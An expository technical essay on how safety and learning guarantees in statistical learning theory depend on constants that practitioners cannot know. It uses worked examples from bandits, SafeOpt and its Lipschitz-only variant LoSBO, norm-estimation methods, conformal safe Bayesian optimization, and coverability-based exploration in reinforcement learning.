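# Learning guarantees that depend on constants practitioners cannot know

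## What a learning guarantee promises and where its constants enter

A learning guarantee is a theorem that, if certain assumptions hold, an algorithm that learns from data will keep some bad outcome below a stated bound, or limit its probability to a stated level. Such theorems come from statistical learning theory, which studies how much data a learner needs and how wrong it can still be after learning. They cover, for example, machines that try new settings without crossing a safety limit, agents that explore an unfamiliar environment, and language models that learn from imperfect scores.

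Most of these theorems contain constants that describe how large, steep or complicated something is, often the unknown environment or objective itself. In that case, the person who deploys the system cannot look up the constant's value and in practice picks one by trial. Whether the theorem still applies with that value depends on where the constant appears in it and on why nobody knows the constant.

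People who work on safety want such theorems because testing copes badly with rare failures, and a theorem can cover cases that nobody has tried. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million uses, a tester needs about three million consecutive uses without a failure, and those uses have to resemble the ones after release. If a single failure would be catastrophic, testers cannot wait for failures to count. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda for training AI systems on learned models of what people want, Leike and colleagues (2018) put guarantees of this kind among their more ambitious hopes and complained of a "dire lack" of them for deep neural networks. Five years later, in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) observed that existing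 methods still did not deliver provable guarantees, and proposed a two-step verification procedure that aims at statistical ones.

### Estimating an average

The simplest useful guarantee concerns an average. Suppose a shipping company insures every parcel for the same maximum sum and wants to know the average damage per parcel, as a fraction of that sum. Each parcel's fraction lies between 0 and 1 because the contract caps the payout. The company inspects n parcels, picked independently at random, and averages the results. It needs to know how large n must be.

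The answer comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a result of 1963 that Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, use throughout their textbook treatment. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|sample average − true average| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

If the company wants the right-hand side to be at most ε, it solves for n and gets

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

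For an error of at most 0.01 at 95% confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. Then ln(2/δ) is about 3.69, and n is about 18,400 parcels.

This example has all the parts of a learning guarantee. The assumptions are that the picks are independent, that they come from the same population as the average in question, and that every value lies in [0, 1]. The bound is ε. The failure probability δ is the chance of an unrepresentative sample. Reducing it from 5% to one in a million only raises n from 18,400 to about 72,500. But δ does not account for false assumptions, so a company that picks its parcels from a single careful depot can still get the wrong answer, however low it sets δ.

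There is also a constant in the formula, though it is invisible because it equals 1. It is the range, the distance between the smallest and the largest possible value. For a general range R the formula becomes

n = R² ln(2/δ) / (2ε²),

so a range of 10 requires about 1.84 million parcels for the same absolute error. If R is unknown, there is no n to name.

Now suppose the contract has no cap, but the company keeps using R = 1 because no payout has ever exceeded the old maximum. Nearly every parcel arrives intact, but one in 100,000 catches fire and costs the company 10,000 times that maximum. The true average damage is then at least 0.1. A sample of 18,400 parcels contains no such fire about 83% of the time. In those cases, the sample average leaves out the 0.1 that fires contribute, which is ten times the error the company thought it had allowed for, and nothing in the sample looks wrong.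 With the correct range, R = 10,000, the guarantee would have required about 1.8 trillion parcels.

### Functions, environments and slopes

Most learners estimate more than a single number. They choose a function, for instance one that predicts the damage to a parcel from its weight and route, out of a set that theorists call the function class. Some restriction of this sort is unavoidable. Without one, a learner needs a number of examples that grows with the number of possible inputs. For a finite class F and losses between 0 and 1, Foster and Rakhlin prove that the function with the best fit to n independent examples has, with probability at least 1 − δ, an expected loss at most

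√( 2 ln(2|F|/δ) / n )

above that of the best function in the class. With a million candidate functions, an excess of 0.01 at 95% confidence takes about 350,000 examples. With a billion candidates it takes about 490,000.

This comparison is with the best function in the class, and even that function may be poor. To conclude that the learner has found the true function, one must also assume realizability, which means that the class contains the true function. In regression, the true function gives the average outcome for each input.

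The range of the losses is again not shown. When Foster and Rakhlin state the result in shorter form, they use a symbol for "less than or equal, up to constants", and they explain that it also absorbs "other problem parameters deemed less important for the present discussion". This is ordinary practice and reasonable for comparing algorithms, but a practitioner can read such a theorem without noticing that it depends on a number they don't have.

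Reinforcement learning adds actions with consequences, and its standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and moves to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Regret is the reward that the learner loses, over all its attempts, compared with a reference policy, usually the best one. If regret grows more slowly than the number of attempts, the average loss per attempt shrinks towards zero.

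Many guarantees also depend on the Lipschitz constant of a function f, which is the steepest rate at which f changes between any two points, or the largest value of |f(x) − f(y)| / |x − y|. Suppose a machine runs 5 degrees below its temperature limit. If its temperature can rise by at most 10 degrees per turn of a dial, every setting within half a turn is safe. But if the true rate is 20 degrees per turn, half a turn may put the machine 5 degrees over the limit.

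### Three roles a constant can play

An input constant is a number that the algorithm must receive before it runs, such as the range in the parcel example or the slope of the temperature curve. If the value is too small, the theorem may not hold, while a value that is too large keeps the theorem valid but makes the algorithm slower or requires more data.

How bad this gets is clearest in the multi-armed bandit, the special case of reinforcement learning in which there is only one state and the learner repeatedly picks one of A actions with unknown average rewards. The classical method, the upper confidence bound algorithm, keeps a running average for each action and adds a margin, which for rewards in [0, 1] is

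√( 2 ln(2T²A/δ) / (number of times tried so far) ),

where T is the number of rounds. It then picks the action with the highest total. The margin comes from a version of Hoeffding's inequality, so it has the range built in. If the real range is larger, the margin is too narrow. A few unlucky rewards early on can then sink the best action below a mediocre one, and the algorithm hardly ever goes back to it.

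In *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, Fan and Glynn (2021) analyze how a wrong variance affects a close relative of this method, which was designed for bell-shaped rewards of known variance. With the right variance, expected regret grows like ln T. When the best action's rewards vary more than the design allows, regret can grow like T to a power r that approaches 1 as the mismatch increases. Over a million rounds, ln T is about 14, while T to the power 0.9 is about 250,000. More exploration makes the method somewhat more robust, but someone still has to decide how much mismatch it should tolerate.

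Hadiji and Stoltz (2020), in *Adaptation to the Range in K-Armed Bandits*, show that an algorithm can work without knowing the range, but with a weaker guarantee on fixed problems. When the range is known, a single method achieves regret of order ln T on each fixed problem and of order √T in the worst case over problems. When it is unknown, a method that keeps the √T worst case cannot do better than order √T on fixed problems either. The worst-case bound is still a multiple of the range, so the user learns how regret grows with T but not how large it is.

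In such a method the range has become a bound-only constant: it appears in the guarantee but not in the algorithm. The ordinary upper confidence bound algorithm has one of these too. On a fixed problem its regret is at most of order

the sum, over all inferior actions, of ln(AT/δ) / Δ,

where Δ is the gap between the average reward of that action and that of the best one. The algorithm never uses Δ and behaves the same whatever anyone believes about it. What goes wrong is the forecast. If the user takes the gaps to be 0.1 and they are really 0.001, the bound is a hundred times larger than the user thinks. In product recommendation this hardly matters, since the method does as well as it can anyway. In a safety case it matters a great deal, because a bound of unknown size cannot show that failures stay under a limit.

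Practitioners cannot know many of the constants in reinforcement learning theory. One is coverability, which measures how well a single data distribution could cover everything that the policies under consideration might visit. Gene Li points out in the blog post *An Incomplete Theory for RL* that even a learner told that coverability is good does not know which distribution achieves it.

A membership assumption is different again, because the truth either lies in the set that the learner considers or it doesn't. Realizability is the usual example. Suppose that the true relation is y = x² for x between −1 and 1, with all values of x equally likely, and that the class contains only straight lines. The best line is flat, at height 1/3. More data brings the learner closer to that line but no closer to the truth, and the line is off by 2/3 at both ends. The guarantee comparing the learner with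 the best function in the class still holds, but it no longer ensures what people wanted, which is a prediction close to the truth.

Enlarging the class makes membership more plausible, and for prediction this often requires few extra examples, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the class's size. In reinforcement learning, even a true membership assumption may not be enough to keep regret low. Foster and Rakhlin report a result by Krishnamurthy and colleagues that for some small classes of environments that include the true one, every algorithm has regret of order at least √(min{S, 2^H} · T), capped at the trivial limit T, where S is the number of states and H is the number of steps per attempt. For H = 30, 2^H is about a billion.

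### Three reasons for not knowing

Sometimes a constant describes something nobody can observe. A company that trains an assistant on user ratings might want a bound that depends on the correlation between ratings and actual helpfulness. Its records contain only the ratings, so it can't estimate that correlation no matter how many ratings it collects.

A milder case comes from optimization, the search for the parameters that minimize a loss. Kreisler, Carmon and Hinder (2026), in *Clipping the Price of Adaptivity at the Tail*, recall that classical methods typically need the Lipschitz constant of the loss and the distance from the starting point to the best solution, which one could measure exactly only after finding that solution. Carmon and Hinder (2024), in *The Price of Adaptivity in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, define the "price of adaptivity" as, roughly, the factor by which a method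 that lacks these constants falls behind the best method that has them. If the distance is uncertain by a factor ρ and the Lipschitz constant by a factor ℓ, the price is at least of order min{ℓ, ρ} · √(ln(1/δ)/T) for T steps. Because of the minimum, this term is large only when both constants are poorly known.

The second obstacle is that no finite amount of data can give an upper bound on some constants. One is the range of an uncapped payout, since the next payout may be larger than any in the sample. Another is the Lipschitz constant of an unknown function, since measurements give only the slopes between tested points and the function may be steeper somewhere in between. Kreisler and colleagues trace the price of adaptivity to the same problem, because the algorithm may never see certain rare samples. They change the problem by clipping the trained model's output when it strays too far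 from that of a fixed reference model, which reduces the price of adaptivity for the two unknown constants to a logarithmic factor. The parcel company similarly imposes a range instead of estimating one when it writes a cap into the contract.

Finally, a constant may be too hard to compute even with a full description of the object. The standard case is the Lipschitz constant of a neural network, which Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, describe as the worst amplification of a change in the input. The common ReLU networks compute functions made of flat pieces, each with its own slope, so one could in principle find the steepest piece by checking them all. But a single hidden layer of 100 neurons on 10 inputs can produce about 19 trillion pieces.

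Computing the constant efficiently is probably impossible in general. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, show that computing it exactly is NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer, so no algorithm can do it efficiently for all of them unless P equals NP. With two or more hidden layers, even approximating it within a constant factor is NP-hard. For convex networks, whose minimum is easy to find, the difficulty depends on how distance is measured. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana prove that computing the exact constant is still hard under Euclidean distance, but Froese and colleagues find an efficient method when distance is the sum of the coordinate differences.

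This is the easiest of the three obstacles to work around. The hardness results concern worst-case networks, and multiplying the largest stretching factors of the individual layers easily gives a safe overestimate. The theorem then holds, but its bound may be far too pessimistic to use. All this assumes that the network's weights are known. The response of a physical machine or a patient has no known weights to calculate from, so data can again only bound its steepest slope from below.

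## SafeOpt: a safety guarantee that needs a bound on an unknown function's norm

SafeOpt is an algorithm that improves a physical system's settings by running trials on the system, and it aims never to try a dangerous setting. Sui, Gotovos, Burdick and Krause introduced it in 2015, and researchers have since used it and its variants to tune robot controllers, a particle accelerator and deep brain stimulation. It guarantees, with a probability the user chooses in advance, that no trial in the whole search is unsafe. But to work out which settings are safe, the algorithm requires the user to supply a constant that measures how complicated the system's unknown response is, and engineers have no established way of finding it.

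An unknown function f gives the performance of every setting x, and a setting is safe if f(x) is at least a threshold h. A trial at x returns f(x) plus measurement noise. The user has to provide at least one setting known to be safe, where the search can start. SafeOpt is a form of Bayesian optimization, a family of methods that need few trials because they use a probabilistic model of f to choose each new one.

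### From a model to a set of safe settings

The model is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. It starts from a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the similarity of two settings: close to 1 for near neighbors and close to 0 for settings far apart. After t measurements, collected in a vector y, the model has an estimate μ and a standard deviation σ for every setting:

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

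σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(x)

Here K contains the kernel values between all pairs of tested settings, k(x) contains those between x and each tested setting, and λ is the assumed variance of the noise. Suppose λ is 0.01 and the only measurement is 3. At the tested setting, the estimate is about 3 and the standard deviation is about 0.1. At a setting whose kernel value with the tested one is 0.5, the estimate falls to about 1.5 and the standard deviation rises to 0.87. Far from the tested setting, the estimate is close to 0 and the standard deviation is close to 1.

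SafeOpt draws a band around the estimate, from μ(x) − βσ(x) to μ(x) + βσ(x), and treats the lower edge ℓ(x) as the worst case. It then extends the set of safe settings outward. If x is already in the set, a neighbor x′ joins it when

ℓ(x) − L · |x − x′| ≥ h,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of f, so the second term is the most that f can drop on the way from x to x′. Within the safe set, the algorithm looks for settings that may turn out to be the best and for settings whose measurement may enlarge the set. It tries the one with the widest band, updates the model and starts the next round.

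The safety proof requires f to stay inside the band at every setting and in every round. Then f(x) is at least ℓ(x), and f(x′) is at least f(x) − L · |x − x′|, which is at least h. If f dips below the lower edge somewhere, the algorithm may count an unsafe setting as safe and try it. The guarantee therefore depends on β, which sets the width of the band, being large enough to keep f inside.

### The norm inside the factor

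In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) examine how people choose β and what it should be. From results in a doctoral thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori, they obtain a value that one can compute and that keeps f inside the band with probability at least 1 − δ:

β = ‖f‖ + (R/√λ) · √( ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ).

R bounds the noise, and the determinant grows as measurements accumulate. The user can calculate everything on the right except ‖f‖, the RKHS norm of the unknown function, and must use a number B that is at least as large in its place.

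With λ = 0.01, R = √λ, δ = 0.01 and one measurement, the second term is about 3.7, so a function with norm 10 needs a β of 13.7. Lowering δ from 1% to one in a million raises β only to 15.7, whereas an error in the norm changes β by the same amount as the error.

RKHS stands for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the space of functions that one can build out of a given kernel. If f is a weighted sum of kernel bumps, f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), its norm is

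‖f‖ = √( Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) ).

A single bump of height 3 has norm 3. For more complicated functions, the norm depends on how fast they change relative to the kernel. Suppose two settings have a kernel value of 0.99. For the common squared exponential kernel, this means they are about a seventh of a length scale apart, where the length scale is the distance over which f is assumed to vary. A function that equals 1 at both settings can have a norm as low as 1.0, while one that swings from 1 to −1 between them has a norm of at least 14.1.

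The norm is a standard mathematical object, but engineers have no feel for its size. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of expressing it, for example as an energy that weights fast oscillations heavily, and found none that lets engineers derive an upper bound from what they realistically know about a machine. Measurements do not give an upper bound either. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) explain in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* that engineers can compute the norm of the simplest function through the data, but this is only a lower bound because the true function may oscillate between the tested settings.

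The formula also contains a membership assumption, namely that f lies in the RKHS of the chosen kernel. This is usually mild, because functions in the space of a typical kernel can approximate any continuous function, though the approximation may have a very large norm. A wrong length scale does more damage. When Fiedler and colleagues gave the algorithm a length scale four times too long, 12.57% of runs included an unsafe trial. (They also report 943 unsafe runs out of 10,000 for the worst function, which is less than that average, so one of the two figures must be wrong.)

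Theorists still assume that the norm is known. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) relaxes the usual conditions on the noise but keeps this assumption. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers whole policies instead of single settings, in an environment with unknown dynamics. It also requires the user to know a bound B for each component of the dynamics.

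### What happens when the factor is wrong

The older formulas for β were so conservative that they could stop the search altogether, and programmers replaced them with fixed values. Fiedler and colleagues list implementations that set β to 2, 3 or 4. Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, know of no application where anyone has determined a norm bound.

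To find out whether this matters, Fiedler and colleagues first tested the band on its own. They built 100 random functions on the interval from −2 to 2, all with norm 10, and for each function generated 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements. With β = 2 and the correct kernel, the function left the band at one or more points in an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across functions. That is close to the largest standard deviation possible for counts between 0 and 10,000 with this average, so for most functions the band must have failed either almost never or almost always. All the measurements came from between 0 and 1, and many of the failures may lie in the stretches without data, where the band is roughly 0 ± 2 whatever f does.

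They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function, with random safe starting points and a threshold slightly below the function's average. With β = 2, the algorithm tried an unsafe setting in 2,862 runs. With the valid formula, the true norm of 10 and δ = 0.01, it never did. When the norm was assumed to be 2.5 instead, it tried an unsafe setting in 1,338 runs, more than 13 times the permitted 1%.

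These counts come from the worst of 100 functions. The table below gives the results for all 100. Final performance is the share of the distance from the threshold to the true maximum that the algorithm's final choice covers. The last row is for LoSBO, a version of SafeOpt that does not use the norm.

| Version | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Search never started | Final performance |
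|---|---|---|---|---|
| β fixed at 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Formula, assumed norm 2.5 | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Formula, true norm 10 | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Formula, assumed norm 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

With an assumed norm of 2.5, the average failure rate is below the promised 1%, so someone surveying many machines could miss the mistake. But the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function, and an owner with one machine needs it to hold for that machine's function.

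Fiedler and colleagues could use the true norm because they had built the functions themselves. They got the Lipschitz constant by calculating the slope on a fine grid and adding 10%. Neither is possible with a real machine whose response is unknown.

The table also shows why assuming a huge norm does not solve the problem. In the example with one measurement and λ = 0.01, the lower edge of the band at the tested setting lies 0.2 below the estimate for β = 2, 1.4 below it for B = 10, and 2.4 below it for B = 20. No neighbor qualifies as safe unless the starting point exceeds the threshold by more than that. Repeating the measurement narrows the band, but even 20 repeats, the entire trial budget in the main comparisons, leave a margin of about 0.5 for B = 20. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a guess of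 five times the true norm left the algorithm without any setting it could try. Without a link between the norm and the machine, an engineer cannot tell whether 20 is far too much or far too little.

### Why tuning is no way out

Practitioners set most constants of this kind by trying a few values and keeping the one that works best. With SafeOpt, each attempt is a run on the real system, and the only sign that β is too small is an unsafe trial, which the algorithm is meant to prevent. Fiedler and colleagues therefore rule out any tuning phase for β.

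A few runs without a failure would be weak evidence of safety. At the average failure rate for β = 2, 20 runs in a row finish without a failure about 45% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs fail takes about 300 runs in a row without a failure, and each run puts the machine at risk.

Fiedler and colleagues go further and argue that a tuned SafeOpt no longer solves the original problem. They decline to compare it with Real-β-SafeOpt, their name for the version with the valid formula. If someone finds a constant by trial and error and then reports a run without violations, the tuning trials are also part of the procedure, which makes it a different algorithm. A search that takes β from experience with earlier applications may well be cautious, but it no longer meets a hard safety requirement.

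This is correct as a point about the theorem, but it does not show that β = 2 or β = 3 is a bad choice in practice. Both Fiedler's and Menn's groups acknowledge that such values have worked in real applications. Whether the risk is acceptable depends largely on how much harm a violation does. If a robot can crash without damage, a few crashes during tuning may be worth it for a better controller, and some methods learn from crashes. Failures in a simulator are also harmless. But a β that was adequate in simulation is adequate on the real machine only if the real response is no more complicated than the simulated one, so the user is again assuming something about the norm.

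### Replacing the norm with a slope and a noise limit

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization, is the repair that Fiedler and colleagues propose. It still uses the Gaussian process to choose among safe settings, but no longer to decide which settings are safe. For that it needs only the Lipschitz constant L and a number E that the measurement error never exceeds. After a measurement y at setting x, a new setting x′ joins the safe set if

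y − E − L · |x − x′| ≥ h.

Since the error is at most E, the true value f(x) is at least y − E. Since f changes by at most L per unit of distance, f(x′) is at least f(x) − L · |x − x′|. Together these bounds put f(x′) at or above h. The search starts from safe settings and adds only safe ones, so every trial is safe with certainty, with no failure probability δ.

In the earlier example of the machine 5 degrees below its temperature limit, suppose the thermometer can be off by 1 degree. LoSBO then allows 0.4 turns of the dial instead of half a turn. If the true rate is 20 degrees per turn rather than 10 and the reading is 1 degree too low, 0.4 turns can put the machine 4 degrees over the limit.

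SafeOpt already needed L, so the new assumption that replaces the norm bound in LoSBO is E, the hard limit on the noise. LoSBO also drops the membership assumption. Its proof does not cover Gaussian noise, the textbook case, because Gaussian noise has no hard limit. LoSBO also lacks SafeOpt's proof that the search eventually reaches the best setting it can reach safely. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO explores badly on some pathological functions, although they saw no such functions in their experiments.

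In return, no value of β can make a trial unsafe. β still affects how quickly the search finds good settings, but the user can tune it freely, even during a run. In the experiments, LoSBO with β = 2 had no unsafe runs and the best final performance. However, the experimenters had again calculated L from functions they knew, so these results don't show what happens when L is wrong.

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, object that L and the noise limit are usually unknown too. Tokmak and colleagues add in the 2025 paper that estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as hard as estimating an RKHS norm. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review of the field, calls finding an upper bound on L "not trivial". Estimating L from trials does not solve the problem, because those trials would already have to be safe and finite data cannot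 bound a slope from above.

Defenders of LoSBO argue that an engineer can judge L, not that L is known. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) suggest deriving it from physics or a detailed simulation, and they leave practitioners to decide case by case whether the result is credible. This seems an advantage over the norm. A claim such as "at most 20 degrees per turn" may be wrong, but colleagues can understand and dispute it.

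Menn and colleagues extended LoSBO to several safety constraints, each with its own slope and noise limit, and used it to tune a test car's path-following controller. The algorithm proposed new parameters after each lap on the test track. The controller improved, and the car never left the track. According to the paper, a sensitivity analysis or simulation data can provide "a reasonable estimate" of each slope. But such an estimate is not a guaranteed upper bound, even after a series of successful laps.

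### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak's group kept the norm and tried to estimate it during the run. Their first algorithm, PACSBO, generates many random functions that agree with the measurements so far, up to noise. Each function is a sum of kernel bumps. The measurements fix some of the bumps, and the others have random centers and random coefficients between −a and a, where the user picks a. The algorithm averages the norms of these functions and adds a safety margin from Hoeffding's inequality. The inequality requires the norms to have a bounded range, which the cap on the coefficients ensures.

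In an example with a true norm of 1, the resulting bound was 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. The bound is valid if the average norm of the random functions is at least as large as the true norm. This assumption replaces the norm bound, and it depends on a. Tokmak and colleagues concede that one can construct functions that violate it, especially functions with a very large norm when there are few measurements and a is small. In one test, they deliberately set a too small. PACSBO still made no unsafe trial, but this was because of a neural network that supplies a first guess of the norm and has no guarantee.

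The successor, from the 2025 paper, replaces the average with a ranking. The algorithm draws 1,000 random functions, sorts them by norm, discards some of the largest norms and uses the largest that remains as B. If the norm of f is another draw from the same distribution, it is unlikely to exceed almost all the others. With the settings in the experiments, the rule allows nearly 80 of the 1,000 to be discarded, and the theorem gives, with 99% confidence, a probability of at least 90% that B is large enough. With δ = 0.01, the probability that the whole search is safe is then at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. This is much weaker than the 99% that SafeOpt guarantees when the user knows the norm.

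In a test on 200 functions, B was too small for two of them, well within the permitted rate. But the test functions were also random sums of kernel bumps, so the assumption was close to true by construction. A real machine's function is not generated this way. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that f is fixed and unknown in the original setting, and write that by treating it as a random draw "we essentially are in the Bayesian setting". The user now chooses a distribution over functions instead of guessing a norm, and the guarantee holds for functions drawn from that distribution.

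The paper also points out why even the true norm can be a poor guide. If a system's state is multiplied by 0.9999 at every step, it settles down, but if the multiplier is 1.0001, it grows exponentially. Performance therefore changes most abruptly at the edge of the dangerous region. A safe search avoids this region, but the region still inflates the norm used for all other settings. The 2025 algorithm explores faster by computing separate norms for small areas around the tested settings. The assumption about random draws then has to hold in each area.

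In *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) do without a norm bound. They draw random functions consistent with the data and use the lowest and highest values among them at each setting as the band. This works even for functions with jumps. They tuned the controller of a real Furuta pendulum, a rod that a rotating arm has to balance upright, over 20 trials without a violation. In place of the norm bound, they assume that f and the sampled functions are independent draws from the same distribution. The user has to choose that distribution, and the paper states that the guarantees depend on the choice.

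Wenzel and colleagues return to a fixed, unknown function and estimate its norm by extrapolation. They measure f on finer and finer grids and calculate the norm of the simplest function through each set of points. These norms climb toward the true one. If f is somewhat smoother than membership in the RKHS requires, theory gives the form of the climb:

(norm on the grid)² ≈ c − c′ · gᵇ,

where g is the size of the largest gap in the grid. Fitting c, c′ and b to the calculated norms and letting g go to zero leaves c as an estimate of the squared norm. A second procedure aims at an upper bound.

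The estimates are very accurate. For the function sin(2πx) and the smoothest kernel in the tests, the true norm is 64.69, the estimate 64.73 and the estimated upper bound 65.03. For the same function and the roughest kernel, the table lists an upper bound of 4.49873, slightly below the true norm of 4.49880, which contradicts the text's claim that the bound always held. This violation is consistent with the paper's remark that the method is "to some extent heuristic", since the theory describes the limit of infinitely fine grids and any real grid is finite.

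Instead of a known norm, this method needs extra smoothness and dense, noise-free measurements that are all safe to take. The tests used up to 513 points in one dimension and 6,561 in two. Engineers can collect this much data when they want a fast approximation of a slow control program, because they can run the slow program on a computer as often as they like. SafeOpt's users have perhaps 20 noisy trials and are not allowed to measure outside the safe set.

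### Accepting a stated rate of violations

Zhang, Park and Simeone gave up the goal of no violations. In *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023), they let the user choose what fraction of trials may be unsafe, which must be greater than zero. Their guarantee holds for any constraint function, without a bound on its norm, a Lipschitz constant or an assumption that it belongs to a particular function space.

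The algorithm corrects β as it goes. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) gives an update of this kind for use inside SafeOpt. It keeps a running score s and changes it after every trial:

new s = old s + η · (v − α),

where v is 1 after an unsafe trial and 0 after a safe one, α is the target rate and η is a step size. The score determines β. With α = 0.1, an unsafe trial raises the score by 0.9η, which widens the band, and each safe trial lowers it by 0.1η, so nine safe trials cancel one violation.

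Adding up the updates over T trials gives

fraction of unsafe trials = α + (final s − initial s) / (ηT).

This follows from arithmetic alone, so it holds for any f. The last term shrinks as T grows, as long as s is bounded above. The user can ensure this by making the band so wide at high scores that only the settings known to be safe from the start remain. For a fixed number of trials, the user sets α slightly below the tolerated rate to leave room for the last term.

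The argument requires the algorithm to know whether each trial was unsafe. If the safety measurement is noisy, Zhang and colleagues need a known limit on how often large errors occur, and the guarantee then holds only with a chosen probability. The user therefore supplies a tolerated violation rate instead of the norm bound, along with this limit on errors if there is noise.

Here β is tuned on the live system, and the theorem still holds because unsafe trials are allowed to serve as feedback. With 20 trials and a tolerated rate of 5%, one trial may be unsafe. A laboratory screening new materials can probably accept that, but a doctor adjusting a patient's brain stimulation cannot.

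## Online exploration: coverability, eluder dimension and completeness

SafeOpt needs the user to supply a bound on the unknown norm before it can assess any setting. The standard guarantees for exploration in reinforcement learning require less information. The numbers that describe how hard the environment is to explore appear only in the regret bound, like the gaps between actions in the bandit bound. But a wrong guess about them can make the user's forecast of the learning time wrong by a factor of 100,000.

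In online exploration, the learner gathers its own data by acting in an unknown environment, whereas offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed data set. The learner acts in episodes of H steps and may change its policy after each episode. Each episode's total reward lies between 0 and 1. Regret compares the learner's reward over T episodes with that of the best policy.

If a state is a camera image, the learner may never see the same state twice, so it has to generalize. It does so using a class F of candidate value functions. Each candidate estimates, for every state and action, the reward still to come if the learner takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. The true value function is written Q*.

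### How much there is to cover

Suppose that at a given step, a policy is in state x and takes action a with probability d(x, a), and that this pair makes up a share μ(x, a) of the data for that step. The concentrability coefficient of the data is the largest ratio between the two:

C_conc(μ) = max d(x, a) / μ(x, a),

where the maximum runs over all policies under consideration, all steps and all pairs of a state and an action. A value of 50 means that no policy visits any pair more than 50 times as often as the data do. If some policy can reach a place that is missing from the data, the coefficient is infinite. When the maximum covers every possible policy, it can grow exponentially with the number of steps, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes.

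Concentrability describes a data set, which an online learner does not have at the start. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, therefore asked how good the best possible data set would be. They call the answer coverability:

C_cov = min over μ of C_conc(μ).

They also prove that coverability, C_cov, equals a quantity that is easier to calculate, the largest of H sums, one for each step. Each sum adds up, over all state-action pairs, the highest probability with which any policy reaches that pair at that step.

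Suppose a robot moves between three rooms and has two actions. If, for each room, some policy is certain to reach it, the sum is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. Suppose the robot now has a camera that shows one of a million images at random in each room, and no two rooms share an image. There are now 3 million states, but no policy can reach a particular image with a probability above one in a million. The sum is 3,000,000 × 2 × 1/1,000,000, which is again 6. Xie and colleagues prove that, for any problem of this kind, C_cov is at most the number of hidden states times the number of actions, however many observations there are. Background events that the learner cannot influence, such as the weather outside the window, do not raise C_cov either.

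At the other extreme, every sequence of actions leads to a different state. With four actions and ten steps, the last step has 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, state-action pairs. For each pair, some policy reaches it with certainty, so C_cov is also 1,048,576.

Many offline methods need only data that cover one good policy. This weaker requirement is useless online because the best policy's own visits always cover that policy perfectly. The coverage coefficient would therefore be 1 in every environment, including those where efficient learning is impossible.

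### How GOLF explores

GOLF is an algorithm from 2021 that Xie and colleagues reanalyzed in terms of coverability. It keeps a list of candidate functions that the data have not yet contradicted, and it tests whether each candidate is consistent from one step to the next. The value that f assigns to an action should equal the reward received now plus the value that f assigns to the best action afterwards. Averaged over the possible next states x′, this target is the Bellman backup of f:

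(backup of f)(x, a) = R(x, a) + E[ max over a′ of f(x′, a′) ],

where R is the average immediate reward.

In each episode, GOLF picks the remaining candidate that promises the highest total reward at the start and acts as if it were true. It adds the observed steps to its data. Then it computes, for every candidate and every step h, the mismatch

L(f_h, f_{h+1}) = Σ ( f_h(x, a) − r − max over a′ of f_{h+1}(x′, a′) )²,

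where the sum runs over all steps h observed so far and f_h is the part of f that applies to step h. It also finds the function in the class that fits the same targets best. If the mismatch of f exceeds that of the best fit by more than a tolerance β at any step, GOLF drops f from the list. When a promise comes true, the policy was about as good as the best one. When it doesn't, the episode supplies evidence against the candidate that made it.

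The theorem sets β = c · ln(TH|F|/δ), where c is the same number for all problems. If the class F is complete, an assumption explained below, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

regret ≤ O( H · √( C_cov · T · ln(TH|F|/δ) · ln T ) ).

β depends only on the planned number of episodes, the number of steps, the number of candidates and the chosen failure probability, all of which the user knows. C_cov appears only in the bound.

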